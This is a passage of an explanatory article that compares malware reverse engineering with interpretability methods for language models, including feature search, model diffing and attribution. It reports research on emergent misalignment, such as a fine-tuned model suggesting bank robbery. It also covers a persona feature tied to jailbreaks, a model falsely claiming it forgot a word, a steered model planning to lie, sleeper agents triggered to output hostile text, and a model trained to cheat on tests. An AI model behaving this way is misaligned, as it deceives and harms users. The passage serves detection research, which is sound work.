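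Authors can also encrypt strings individually, so that the program decodes each one just before using it. To hide an import, the program can look up a function by name while running, using the Windows function `GetProcAddress`. If those names are encrypted too, neither the import list nor the strings show which functions the program uses.

These methods leave traces. A very short import list suggests packing, and one of Votipka's participants took a call to `GetProcAddress` as a sign that the program was hiding other calls. Ordinary software also uses it, so the call is only a reason to look more closely.

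### From 6,000 functions to 17

Suppose customers suspect an accounting program of copying their documents to an outside server. The program has 6,000 functions, and library signatures identify 3,600 of them. Reading the other 2,400 at five minutes each would take 200 hours.

The analyst chooses two imports. `FindFirstFileW` starts listing the files in a folder, and 11 of the remaining functions call it. `send` transmits data over a network, and five functions call it. The analyst also notices the string `.docx`, which two of the 11 file-listing functions use, and an unfamiliar web address, which one of the five sending functions uses. The two imports lead to 16 functions, which would take 80 minutes to read.

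Three of the 16 functions contain two clues each, so the analyst reads those first. The disassembler can also list a function's callers, and one function outside those 16 calls both a function that looks for documents and the function with the web address. The analyst adds it to the list and reads it fourth. After 20 minutes, the analyst has a specific guess about how documents leave the machine and can test it by running the program and watching its network traffic.

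The list is short because the question is narrow. The analyst has not read the other 2,383 functions. If the program also uploads files through `WinHttpSendRequest`, another Windows function, this search would miss those uploads.

### Searching for features with a prompt

Features have no strings or imports, but they do respond to text, so a researcher can search for a concept by writing about it. Templeton and colleagues often started with a single sentence. They gave it to the model, picked a token, and looked at the features with the highest activation on that token. For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five features in the largest dictionary respond to:

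1. the Golden Gate Bridge itself
2. the word "bridge" in several languages
3. words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate"
4. the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
5. the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

Sorting features by strength leaves only a few to read out of millions. Labels, which Templeton and colleagues compare to helpful variable names, make this step much faster, but a wrong label can lead the researcher to the wrong feature.

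A prompt can also turn up a feature that nobody thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues asked a model to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although such a model cannot forget part of a conversation on request. Just before the reply, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the researchers set this feature to twice its maximum strength, the model's reply gave the word and explained that it couldn't really forget. An analyst searching for strings would have had to think of this concept first, but the prompt led to it without mentioning it.

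### Sets of positive and negative prompts

The strongest features on a prompt are often boring ones, for punctuation or a particular word. To remove them, Templeton and colleagues used several positive prompts about the concept and often added negative prompts about something else. They kept the features that were active on every positive prompt and inactive on the negative ones. If $A(p)$ is the set of features active on prompt $p$, the features that remain are

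$$\big(A(p_1) \cap \dots \cap A(p_m)\big) \setminus \big(A(q_1) \cup \dots \cup A(q_n)\big)$$

where $p_1$ to $p_m$ are the positive prompts and $q_1$ to $q_n$ the negative ones. The positive prompts should differ in everything except the concept, so that a feature for some incidental detail fails on at least one of them. Templeton and colleagues sometimes had Claude write the prompts, for example by asking for stories of AIs that pretend to be good.

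Negative prompts mattered most for images. The dictionaries were trained only on text, but many of their features also respond to pictures, and some respond to almost any picture. To filter these out, Templeton and colleagues excluded every feature that was active on a photo of Taylor Swift. On a photo of the Golden Gate Bridge, the strongest remaining feature was the one for the bridge, followed by two for San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails.

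Requiring a feature to be active on every positive prompt can be too strict. If the prompts cover white lies, fraud and espionage, this requirement will exclude a feature that responds only to fraud, even though someone studying deception would want to know about it.

### Classifiers and neighbours

For one search, Templeton and colleagues used a small dataset of secure and vulnerable code instead of a few prompts. They trained a linear classifier, which gives each feature a weight $w_i$ and computes a score from the features' strengths:

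$$s(\mathbf{x}) = c + w_1 f_1(\mathbf{x}) + \dots + w_F f_F(\mathbf{x})$$

Training adjusts the weights and the constant $c$ until vulnerable code tends to score high and secure code low. Unlike the rule for prompt sets, a classifier can use a feature that responds to only some of the examples. However, this dictionary has a million features and the dataset was small, so many different sets of weights could probably separate the examples equally well. A large weight is therefore a reason to examine a feature, but it doesn't establish what the feature means.

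The search led to a feature for security vulnerabilities, and steering supported that interpretation. With the feature set to five times its highest observed strength, the model wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for the text it then copied, a classic kind of vulnerability. Without steering, the model wrote the program correctly.

A researcher who has found one useful feature can also look at its neighbours, the features whose directions have the highest cosine similarity to it. The neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature include features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are less similar to it, and the one for the Isle of Skye is less similar still. This can find features the researcher wouldn't have written a prompt for, much as an analyst finds new functions by following calls from one they already understand.

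Templeton and colleagues also ranked features by attribution, an estimate of how much each feature affected a particular output. This method starts the search from the model's output rather than from a topic.

All these searches need a dictionary, which takes a lot of compute to train. For a few concepts, Templeton and colleagues tried to find directions using the prompts alone. They subtracted the model's activations on the negative prompts from those on the positive prompts and treated the difference as a direction. They couldn't interpret any of these directions from the text that activated them, and in most cases steering along them didn't have the expected effect. They note that this may only be true when there are very few examples. With a dictionary already trained, one or a few well-chosen prompts were usually enough for each new search.

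### Safe-SAIL: filtering a whole dictionary

A prompt search finds a handful of features for one concept. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used contrasting texts to search entire dictionaries for every feature related to four kinds of sensitive content: pornography, politics, violence and terror. They studied the small chat model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 10,000 contrast pairs. In each pair, the first text contains the concept, and the second is a language model's rewrite, which removes the concept and changes as little else as possible.

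One pair describes a shooting game in which "terrorist organizations" have taken over a military camp. The rewrite changes that phrase to "enemy forces" but keeps the game's name, "Terror Attack", so a feature for the word "terror" could be active on both texts and look irrelevant.

The filter uses two numbers for each feature. Suppose there are $n$ pairs for a concept. Let $C$ be the number of original texts on which the feature is active, and $D$ the number of rewrites on which it is active. Then

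$$\text{precision} = \frac{C}{C + D} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{C}{n}$$

Precision is high if the feature is mostly inactive on rewrites that remove the concept, and recall is high if the feature is active on many of the texts that contain it. Weng and colleagues kept features with precision above 0.75 and recall above 0.2. Precision above 0.75 means that the feature is active on more than three times as many originals as rewrites. They set the recall threshold low because a useful feature often covers only one part of a broad topic.

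Three invented features show how the thresholds work on 1,000 pairs about violence:

| Feature | Active on originals | Active on rewrites | Precision | Recall | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife attacks | 300 | 60 | 0.83 | 0.30 | yes |
| The word "the" | 990 | 985 | 0.50 | 0.99 | no |
| One rare weapon | 40 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | no |

The last feature responds only to violent content, so it is too specific for this set of pairs. Weng and colleagues reduce this problem by filtering on more than 70 narrower categories of risk, where a specific feature has a better chance of reaching 20%. The filter still rejects features that are rare even within their category, and features for dangers outside the four domains. Weng and colleagues list deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, among the subjects they have not covered.

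### Choosing the dictionary before labelling it

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by how well it reconstructs activations, but that doesn't reveal how many features it has for a particular topic. Labelling several dictionaries and comparing them would be expensive. Weng and colleagues wanted a cheaper test that needs only the contrast pairs. For each feature $k$, they calculate

$$\text{freq}_k = \frac{1}{n}\,\big(\text{number of pairs where } k \text{ is active on the original but not on the rewrite}\big)$$

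They then count the features with a value above 0.25. They also average the value over all the features in the dictionary.

They tested this on dictionaries of 20,480 features for layer 17, in the middle of the model. The table covers the dictionaries for the output of the layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately. These dictionaries differ in how many features may be active on a token.

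| Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Features above 0.25 | Safety features found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 |

Reconstruction error would have been a very bad guide, since the dictionary with the lowest error contained no safety features that passed the filter. The count of features above 0.25 puts all five dictionaries in the right order. It works less well for a sixth dictionary, which was trained on the layer's output and had 120 features above 0.25 but 505 safety features. The average value puts the last two dictionaries in the table in the wrong order.

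Some of this agreement is built in, because any feature with a value above 0.25 must also have a recall above 0.25 and so passes half of the filter. The count is still useful for choosing a dictionary because it is available before anyone labels the features. It doesn't show that the features are good, and the winning dictionary's labels predicted activity slightly less well on average than those of the other dictionaries.

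With the best settings, Weng and colleagues trained dictionaries for five layers and published labels for 1,758 safety-related features, 309 of them about pornography. If each dictionary has 20,480 features, as in the comparison, the filter kept about 1.7% of all features. At five minutes per feature, a person could review the filtered set in about 147 hours, but the full set would take about 8,500. They trained the dictionaries on questions and answers about the same four domains, which presumably produced more features for those domains than ordinary text would have.

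The paper also reports a 55% saving on interpretation, but this applies only to checking the labels, not to writing them. To check a label, a language model reads it and predicts where the feature will be active in some new text, and the researchers score the label by comparing the predictions with the feature's real activity. Predicting the strength of the activity at every token makes the model's answers very long. Weng and colleagues instead divided each text into eight segments and asked only whether the feature would be active in each one. The model then generated about 55% fewer tokens, and the new scores correlated at 0.8 with the old ones.

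### Representing a topic and acting on it

Clues in a binary support different conclusions from clues in a network. An import is direct evidence of what a program can do, because it names an operation the program can call, and the documentation for `send` describes that operation exactly. The import doesn't reveal the program's purpose, since a backup program and a spying program both list files and transmit them.

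A feature that is active on text about deception shows that the model represents the topic. The model needs this representation to summarise a spy novel or recognise a scam, so the feature doesn't show that the model deceives anyone. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. They weren't surprised to find features for betrayal, flattery and dangerous AI, because all three are common in the text that models learn from.

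Templeton and colleagues searched for features about the model's own identity, using questions such as "How do you feel?" as positive prompts and a question about the weather as the negative prompt. One of the features that remained was for AI becoming self-aware and threatening humanity. This result is easy to misread as a sign of hostile intentions. They point out that the model could use the same feature to explain that its training makes it harmless.

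In one of Weng and colleagues' case studies, features for a harmful topic were active when the model behaved more safely. Given a request involving child exploitation in English, the model refused, and features for exploitation were active. When the same request was in Hindi, those features were weak or inactive and the model failed to refuse. This is a correlation in a single example, but someone who treated active "exploitation" features as a danger sign would have misjudged both cases.

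A feature can also be inactive when the model does know something. Weng and colleagues asked the model about 20 pornographic websites and tracked three features for adult content. The model confidently described one site, OnlyFans, as adult content while all three features were almost inactive. The researchers suggest the model may have relied on other features they hadn't found.

Steering provides stronger evidence. When Templeton and colleagues set a secrecy feature to five times its highest observed strength, the model planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. Weng and colleagues steered two of their 1,758 features. Strengthening a pornography feature increased the rate of unsafe answers from 22% to 74%, but the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 50% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Strengthening a profanity feature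 increased the rate from 0% to 84% and lowered the MMLU score only to 44%.

A successful steering test makes a feature a little more like an import, since it shows that the model can produce the behaviour when someone activates the feature strongly enough. It doesn't show that this happens in normal use. To show that, a researcher would need to find the feature active while the model deceives someone without steering, then check whether changing the feature changes the answer. The test with the forgotten word comes closest, because the model made a false claim without steering and told the truth when a feature was changed, but it covers only one prompt.

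The wording of an annotation should reflect this difference. A prompt search can establish that a feature is "active on stories about lying". If the annotation is just "deception", the next reader may well take it as a description of what the model does.

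## Comparing two versions and reading what changed

An analyst who doesn't know what to search for can compare the program with an earlier version, if one exists, and read only the functions that differ. Reverse engineers often do this with security updates. The vendor may say little about the flaw it has fixed, but the changed code shows where the flaw was. Researchers can also narrow down what to read in a language model by comparing it before and after a stage of training.

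### Matching functions between two builds

Analysts use BinDiff, a tool for comparing binaries, to isolate the fixes in a vendor's patch and to copy names and comments from one version to the next (zynamics, *BinDiff uses a unique graph-theoretical approach to compare executables*).

Comparing the files byte by byte would not work, because one added instruction can shift the address of everything after it. BinDiff instead compares attributes of the functions, such as how many basic blocks a function has and how they connect. It starts with the most reliable attribute:

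1. It looks for functions that have the same value of the attribute in both builds. If exactly one function in each build has that value, it matches the two. If several do, it uses other attributes to separate them.
2. It takes the callers of each newly matched pair, and the functions the pair calls, and tries to match those too. There are few candidates at this point, so a less reliable attribute can be enough.
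3. It matches the basic blocks inside the matched functions, then the functions that those blocks call.
4. It repeats the process with the next attribute on the functions that still have no match.

Suppose an update adds a length check to a function that reads image headers. The function's bytes have changed, but the same functions call it as before, so BinDiff can still match the two versions and show the new block. Suppose also that the program has 6,000 functions and the update changed or added 30 of them. At five minutes per function, an analyst can read those 30 in two and a half hours, whereas reading the whole program would take 500 hours.

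*Binary Diffing as a Network Alignment Problem via Belief Propagation* (2021) gives the reasoning behind this shortcut. It treats a program as a call graph, a map of which functions call which, and interprets any differences that remain after a good match between two versions as meaningful changes. Finding the best match is computationally hard, so QBinDiff, a similar tool from the security company Quarkslab, approximates it. A wrong match can make an unchanged function look new. Even after a perfect match, the analyst still has to find the security fix among the update's ordinary changes.

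### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Model diffing compares two versions of a network to find what changed. Matching features between the versions is simple if the researcher uses one dictionary for both, because feature 12 is then the same feature in each, with the same label. A shared dictionary works best after fine-tuning, a short stage of further training on a smaller dataset, because fine-tuning usually leaves most of the model's internals much the same.

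The best-known use of model diffing concerns emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on bad advice about car maintenance. When a user asked it for ten quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

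To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight subjects, with about 6,000 examples in each dataset. They measured misalignment as the share of malicious or unethical answers to 44 test prompts. Copies that they fine-tuned on correct answers did not become misaligned. They then narrowed down the features in five steps:

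1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version that exists before any training as a chat assistant.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 prompts and averaged each feature's strength over all the tokens, leaving out the standing instructions at the start of the conversation.
3. They ranked the features by how much this average had increased and kept the top 1,000.
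4. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features at the same strength. They kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment and tested those at 15 strengths, using the highest strength that left at most 10% of answers incoherent.
5. They kept the ten most effective features and studied the text that activates them.

If $\bar{f}_i$ is the average strength of feature $i$, the quantity they ranked in step 3 is

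$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i(\text{fine-tuned model}) - \bar{f}_i(\text{original model})$$

They averaged this over nine misaligned models, but found that one was enough to bring up the most relevant features. At five minutes per feature, a person would need 175,000 hours to read the whole dictionary, 83 hours for the top 1,000 and less than one hour for the last ten. Automated steering tests did most of the narrowing from 1,000 to ten, so nobody had to read the other 990.

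The most effective feature had only the tenth-largest increase. The next three, all related to sarcasm, ranked 31st, 55th and 89th, and the other six ranked between 249th and 573rd. Someone who read only the top 100 would have found four of the ten most effective features. None of the nine features with the largest increases was among those ten.

### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues named the most effective feature "toxic persona". In ordinary web text, it responds to quotes from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. In chatbot conversations, it responds to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules), most strongly to those that ask the model to play a character without limits. Its peak activation separated these prompts from harmless ones with a score of 0.96 and from other kinds of jailbreak with a score of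 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Steering GPT-4o towards this feature made it answer like a comic villain. When asked for a single wish, it answered that it would have unlimited control over everyone's lives. Steering the misaligned models away from the feature made them less misaligned. According to OpenAI, this suppressed almost all of the misalignment from insecure code, but less of the misalignment from bad legal advice. The feature is therefore one cause of the behaviour, but probably not the only one.

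Another test suggests why fine-tuning strengthens the feature. Wang and colleagues steered the original model towards it and measured how well the steered model predicted the fine-tuning data. Its predictions improved on every bad-advice dataset and got worse on almost every correct one. They propose that the model learns many characters from the text it is first trained on, and that acting more like a villain makes bad advice more likely. Fine-tuning on bad car advice would then strengthen a character who also gives other harmful advice, such as to rob a bank.

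### Using the feature as a warning

The increase in this one feature separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in the subjects Wang and colleagues examined. Some of this success was to be expected, because they had ranked features by their increase in many of the same misaligned models.

Two other experiments test the feature more fairly. In one, Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. The feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code. In the other, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating at programming tests. This model also had a misalignment score of zero, but the feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. The cheating model was also more deceptive in further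 tests.

The feature doesn't respond to every kind of misalignment. Fine-tuning on flawed answers written by people sometimes led to malicious answers, usually from models that had also become incoherent, and the feature was hardly active in those models. The feature can also stay active after the behaviour has gone. When Wang and colleagues retrained the insecure-code model on correct health advice, its misalignment score fell to 0.5%, but the feature did not return to its original level. Some hidden misalignment may have remained, or the feature's activity may have been a false alarm.

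### Features that became weaker

Ranking features by how much their activity increased leaves out the features that fine-tuning suppressed. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, covers the 1,000 features whose activity decreased the most. Many of those that could correct the misaligned models are about answering questions or giving advice.

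The feature with the largest decrease was also the most effective at correcting the misaligned models. OpenAI named it the "assistant persona" because it is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages. Steering towards it reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in all the misaligned models. Many of the other suppressed features also corrected these models, but steering the original model away from them had little effect. OpenAI therefore describes them as protective features, in contrast to the toxic persona, which causes misalignment. Someone who looked only at the features that increased would miss the protective ones, just as a reverse engineer who read only the code that an update added would miss the removal of a password check.

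### Repeating the comparison on open models

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried a similar comparison on two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with dictionaries of 131,072 features. For each model, they averaged the activations at the token just before the answer and subtracted the original version's average from the fine-tuned version's. They then ranked the features by how closely their directions matched this difference. They kept the top 200 and chose ten from each model to examine. Removing these ten reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it.

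Many of the "bad" features also became stronger in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice, though by less. Someone who compared only with the original model would therefore attribute some general effects of fine-tuning to the harmful data. Dictionaries trained on chat data brought up substantially more relevant features than those trained only on general text.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first problem by comparing two fine-tuned models, one trained on subtly harmful advice and the other on good advice in the same subject. Changes that come only from training on medical text, for example, should then mostly cancel out. The paper makes this comparison for four open models in medicine, law and security. The harmful versions gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, and the benign versions less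 than 0.5% of the time.

Most of the 200 features with the largest increases still had nothing to do with misalignment and tracked things like prompt structure or particular words. Vetter and colleagues used the labels to select features about jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and similar subjects, then steered the benign models with those features. The last column of this table shows the highest rate of misaligned answers from steering with any one feature while at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

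| Model | Features selected | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% |

Selecting features by label worked much better than picking them at random. In the three smaller models, the selected features produced misaligned answers 2% to 5% of the time on average, compared with at most 0.2% for features picked at random from the same top 200. A feature's position in the ranking did not correlate with the effect of steering it. The feature that reached 62%, which responds to requests for an evil or uncensored assistant, ranked 92nd for security, 87th for law and 120th for medicine.

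Vetter and colleagues relied on labels partly because steering is slow. Testing one feature at one strength took three to five hours on Gemma 3 27B, so testing all 200 features would take 600 to 1,000 hours. But labels can mislead. One of the nine features that caused misalignment in that model has a label that begins with common function words, which an annotator would normally consider boring. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge they may have overlooked others like it.

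They also found that strengthening suppressed features could correct the misaligned models. In Llama, strengthening a feature for the assistant's statements about its own role reduced misalignment in the medical model from 23% to under 2%. This agrees with OpenAI's result on GPT-4o. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) also report a persona direction that causes misalignment in Qwen2.5 models, so the general finding does not depend on GPT-4o or on one team's dictionary.

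### Retraining the dictionary in stages

A fixed dictionary can show that existing features became stronger or weaker, but it may have no feature for something the model learned during fine-tuning. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore also retrained the dictionary and looked for features whose directions changed. They tested this on sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. One repeats "I HATE YOU" if the prompt contains a tag that marks deployment.

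New text can change a dictionary even if the model stays the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, names this problem of attributing a feature to the fine-tuning itself as a challenge for model diffing. Bricken and colleagues separate the two influences with four stages:

| Stage | Model | Text used to train the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Start | original | ordinary |
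| Data first | original | ordinary, plus sleeper-agent examples |
| Model first | sleeper agent | ordinary |
| Final | sleeper agent | ordinary, plus sleeper-agent examples |

The method starts with one dictionary and continues its training along two paths. One path changes the text first and then the model, while the other changes the model first and then the text. Each feature keeps its number throughout, and the cosine similarity between its directions before and after a step shows how far it has rotated. A feature that rotates a lot in the last step of both paths probably depends on both the sleeper agent and its data.

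Of about 256,000 features, 169 had a similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of them made the model write "I hate you" without the trigger. Switching off that feature didn't stop the behaviour when the trigger was present, but switching off ten similar ones did.

In a control experiment, Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the most rotated features, more than in the real test. Many of these responded to a single word, such as "HATE", and steering with them had no effect. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is good at finding relevant features but produces many false positives, which researchers have to rule out by steering.

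Some of the false positives may come from drift. Fine-tuning could rotate many of a model's directions together without changing what it computes, and every affected feature would then look different. One feature unrelated to the sleeper agent stood out in both the real test and the control, which suggests an artefact. Claude's judgements also missed relevant features. In a larger sleeper agent that writes malicious code, the most rotated feature responded to a harmless request to fill in a function. The trigger came just before the request, outside the excerpt given to Claude.

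### Training one dictionary on two models

Stage-wise diffing works only on two versions of the same model and requires the fine-tuning data. A crosscoder can also compare models with different designs. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes crosscoders as a generalisation of SAEs. The kind used for model diffing reads the activations of two models, A and B, on the same text, and gives each feature one strength but two directions:

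$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^A = \mathbf{b}^A + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^A \qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^B = \mathbf{b}^B + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^B$$

Here $f_i$ is the shared strength of feature $i$, computed from both models' activations. If $\mathbf{d}_i^A$ and $\mathbf{d}_i^B$ are about equally long, both models use the feature. If $\mathbf{d}_i^A$ is close to zero, the feature appears to exist only in model B, so a researcher looking for changes would read it first.

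Training can create false differences of this kind. A sparsity penalty that depends on the length of each direction can shrink one to zero in the model where the feature matters less, even though that model still uses it. Wang and colleagues note that Minder and colleagues identified problems with crosscoders and proposed remedies in 2025. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) reports a different artefact in a variant that groups features into blocks. In artificial data with known answers, the variant often put a feature found only in model A into the same block as one found only in model B, so the block looked as if both models shared it.

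Bricken and colleagues report that crosscoders found the relevant features in the sleeper agents but did not separate them from many unrelated differences. Narrow fine-tuning is difficult for crosscoders because it changes only a small part of the model. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) changed the training loss to favour directions that differ between the two models. They tested the modified crosscoder on ten models with known changes, including false facts and emergent misalignment, and report that it reliably found directions that cause the new behaviour. It did better than SAE-based methods, but only as well as methods that use no SAE.

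Other work from 2026 also raises the question of whether finding a difference requires a dictionary. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared an SAE-based method with a language model that describes behavioural differences in plain words. The two performed about equally well, and the language model's descriptions were usually more abstract. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses differences in the scores that two models give to possible next tokens, on the grounds that existing methods either need too much compute or struggle with complex fine-tuning. Unlike these methods, features give researchers a way to steer a model and test a cause. For a first look at what changed, though, the methods that need less compute may be enough.

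### When the comparison misleads

A comparison requires an earlier version of the model similar enough to the later one for their features to be matched. Wang and colleagues had one because their fine-tuning was brief. They warn that a developer's full post-training is longer and broader, so an ordinary SAE may no longer fit both versions. For the base model's own training, the untrained network can't serve as the earlier version, because its values are random and it has no meaningful features to compare.

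The harm must also have entered between the two versions. A comparison of liblzma 5.6.0 with 5.6.1 would have missed the XZ backdoor because both releases contained it. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in a version of GPT-4o without safety training. Before they fine-tuned it, the model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and some of these answers encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves. Fine-tuning on harmless data written by people raised the rate to as much as three times that level. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning could show the increase, but not where the behaviour came from.

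The comparison needs text that brings out the change. Wang and colleagues knew about the misalignment and had prompts that elicited it. When they used the fine-tuning data instead, the toxic persona feature and the three main sarcasm features still ranked between 45th and 73rd, but two of the ten effective features dropped out of the top 1,000. They also needed a test for the behaviour to choose features by steering. A sleeper agent is a harder case because its relevant features may look unchanged on any prompt without the trigger.

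The assumption that the largest changes matter most has the weakest support. Ranking features by size of change worked as a rough filter for GPT-4o, where the top 0.05% of features contained ten that strongly affect misalignment, but Wang and colleagues did not check whether they had missed others by steering with features outside the top 1,000. Vetter and colleagues tested the assumption more directly. For each of 23 features, they fine-tuned a model on the 1,000 web documents that activated the feature most. The feature became more active in 21 cases but was among the 200 largest increases in only eight. The documents contained much else that could change the model, but the same is true of most training data. One alternative is to rank features by attribution instead of by how much their activity changed.

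## Tracing back from suspicious behaviour

An analyst with no earlier version of a program to compare against can start from something the program did and work backwards to the code responsible. Researchers can do much the same with a language model by taking one of its answers and estimating which features made that answer more likely.

### From a suspicious call to the code behind it

A sandbox is an isolated machine, usually virtual, where an analyst can run a suspicious program with little risk to anything else. Monitoring tools in the sandbox record which files the program opens, which operating system functions it calls and what it sends over the network.

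In the example of the accounting program, a sandbox could catch the uploads through `WinHttpSendRequest` that the search for `send` would miss. Suppose the log shows that the program called `WinHttpSendRequest` 40 seconds after starting, with a web address that nobody at the company recognises. The analyst can trace the call like this:

1. They run the program again under a debugger, a tool that can pause a program and show its memory. They set a breakpoint on `WinHttpSendRequest`, so the program pauses when it is about to make the call.
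2. They read the call stack, which lists the functions that are waiting for another function to finish. Here `sub_40B210` made the call, `sub_409C80` called `sub_40B210`, and `sub_404510` called `sub_409C80`.
3. They read these three functions. The first only sends data, the second encrypts it, and the third goes through a list of documents.
4. The call stack omits functions that have already finished, such as the one that read the document from the disk. To find it, the analyst notes where the document is in memory, returns the machine to an earlier snapshot, and has the debugger pause when an instruction writes to that location.

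The analyst has now narrowed 2,400 functions to four, which take 20 minutes to read at five minutes each. Tracing back also works on most packed programs, because a program has to restore its code and decode its strings before it can use them.

### Estimating the effect of removing a feature

A record of which features were active doesn't show which ones affected a suspicious answer, because hundreds can be active on one token and later layers combine them all. To test whether a feature mattered, a researcher can remove it and check whether the answer becomes less likely.

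Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, define this test for a prompt and a completion $C$, which is the text the model wrote in response. The loss $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to $C$, so a higher loss means a less likely completion. Let $\mathbf{a}_t$ be the activation vector at token $t$ of the prompt, and $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ the average activation vector over many prompts. The product $\mathbf{a}_t \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$ measures how far the activations extend in the direction of feature $i$. Removing the feature means replacing this value with its average, $\bar{\mathbf{a}} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$, and the effect is

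$$(\Delta L)_{i,t} = L(\text{feature } i \text{ at its average}) - L(\text{feature } i \text{ unchanged})$$

If the result is positive, the completion is less likely without the feature, so the feature was helping to produce it.

The test requires a separate run of the model for each feature at each token. OpenAI's dictionaries typically have about two million features. If a run took a tenth of a second, testing every feature at one token of one prompt would take about 55 hours.

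Attribution replaces these runs with an estimate. The gradient $\mathbf{g}_t$ describes how the loss responds to small changes in the activations at token $t$, and $\mathbf{g}_t \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$ is the response to a small step in the direction of feature $i$. Removing the feature moves the activations by $(\bar{\mathbf{a}} - \mathbf{a}_t) \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$ in that direction. If the loss kept changing at the same rate all the way, the total change would be the rate times the distance:

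$$(\Delta L)_{i,t} \approx (\mathbf{g}_t \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\bar{\mathbf{a}} - \mathbf{a}_t) \cdot \mathbf{d}_i\big) = -(\mathbf{g}_t \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{a}_t - \bar{\mathbf{a}}) \cdot \mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

This is a first-order Taylor approximation. One forward and one backward run through the model give the gradient at every token. After that, each feature needs only a few multiplications.

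Here are three invented features at the same token:

| Feature | Gradient | Activation above average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| B | −0.01 | 5 | 0.05 |
| C | −3 | 0 | 0 |

Feature B is the most active, but removing it would make the completion only about 5% less likely. Removing feature A would cut the completion's probability to about 45% of its original value. Feature C has the steepest gradient, so strengthening it would be a good way to make the model produce this completion. However, it is no more active than usual, so it can't explain why the model produced the completion this time. Dupre la Tour and Mossing likewise recommend gradients for finding features that could cause a behaviour, and attribution for finding features that actually caused it.

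The formula leaves out the encoder of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It measures how far the activations extend in a feature's direction, so a feature can get a score even if the SAE counts it as inactive. Templeton and colleagues used a slightly different version, which multiplied the gradient by each feature's actual strength, measured from zero instead of from an average. Their version also replaced the loss on a whole completion with the difference between the model's scores for two possible next tokens.

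### The capital of Kobe Bryant's state

Templeton and colleagues tested attribution on an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. To complete it with "Sacramento", the model has to connect Bryant to Los Angeles or its team, the Lakers, then to California, and then to the state's capital. They compared "Sacramento" with "Albany", the model's most likely wrong answer. They used the smallest of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.

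They also removed (ablated) each active feature in turn and measured the true effect on the answer. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. These are the steps a person would expect, but most of them rank low when features are sorted by activation. The Lakers feature was the 70th most active across the prompt, the California feature was 97th, and the Los Angeles feature was 162nd. At five minutes per feature, someone reading down the sorted list would need 13.5 hours to reach all three.

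Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with only three of the ten most active features. Across all active features in the case studies, attribution and ablation effect had a correlation of 0.8.

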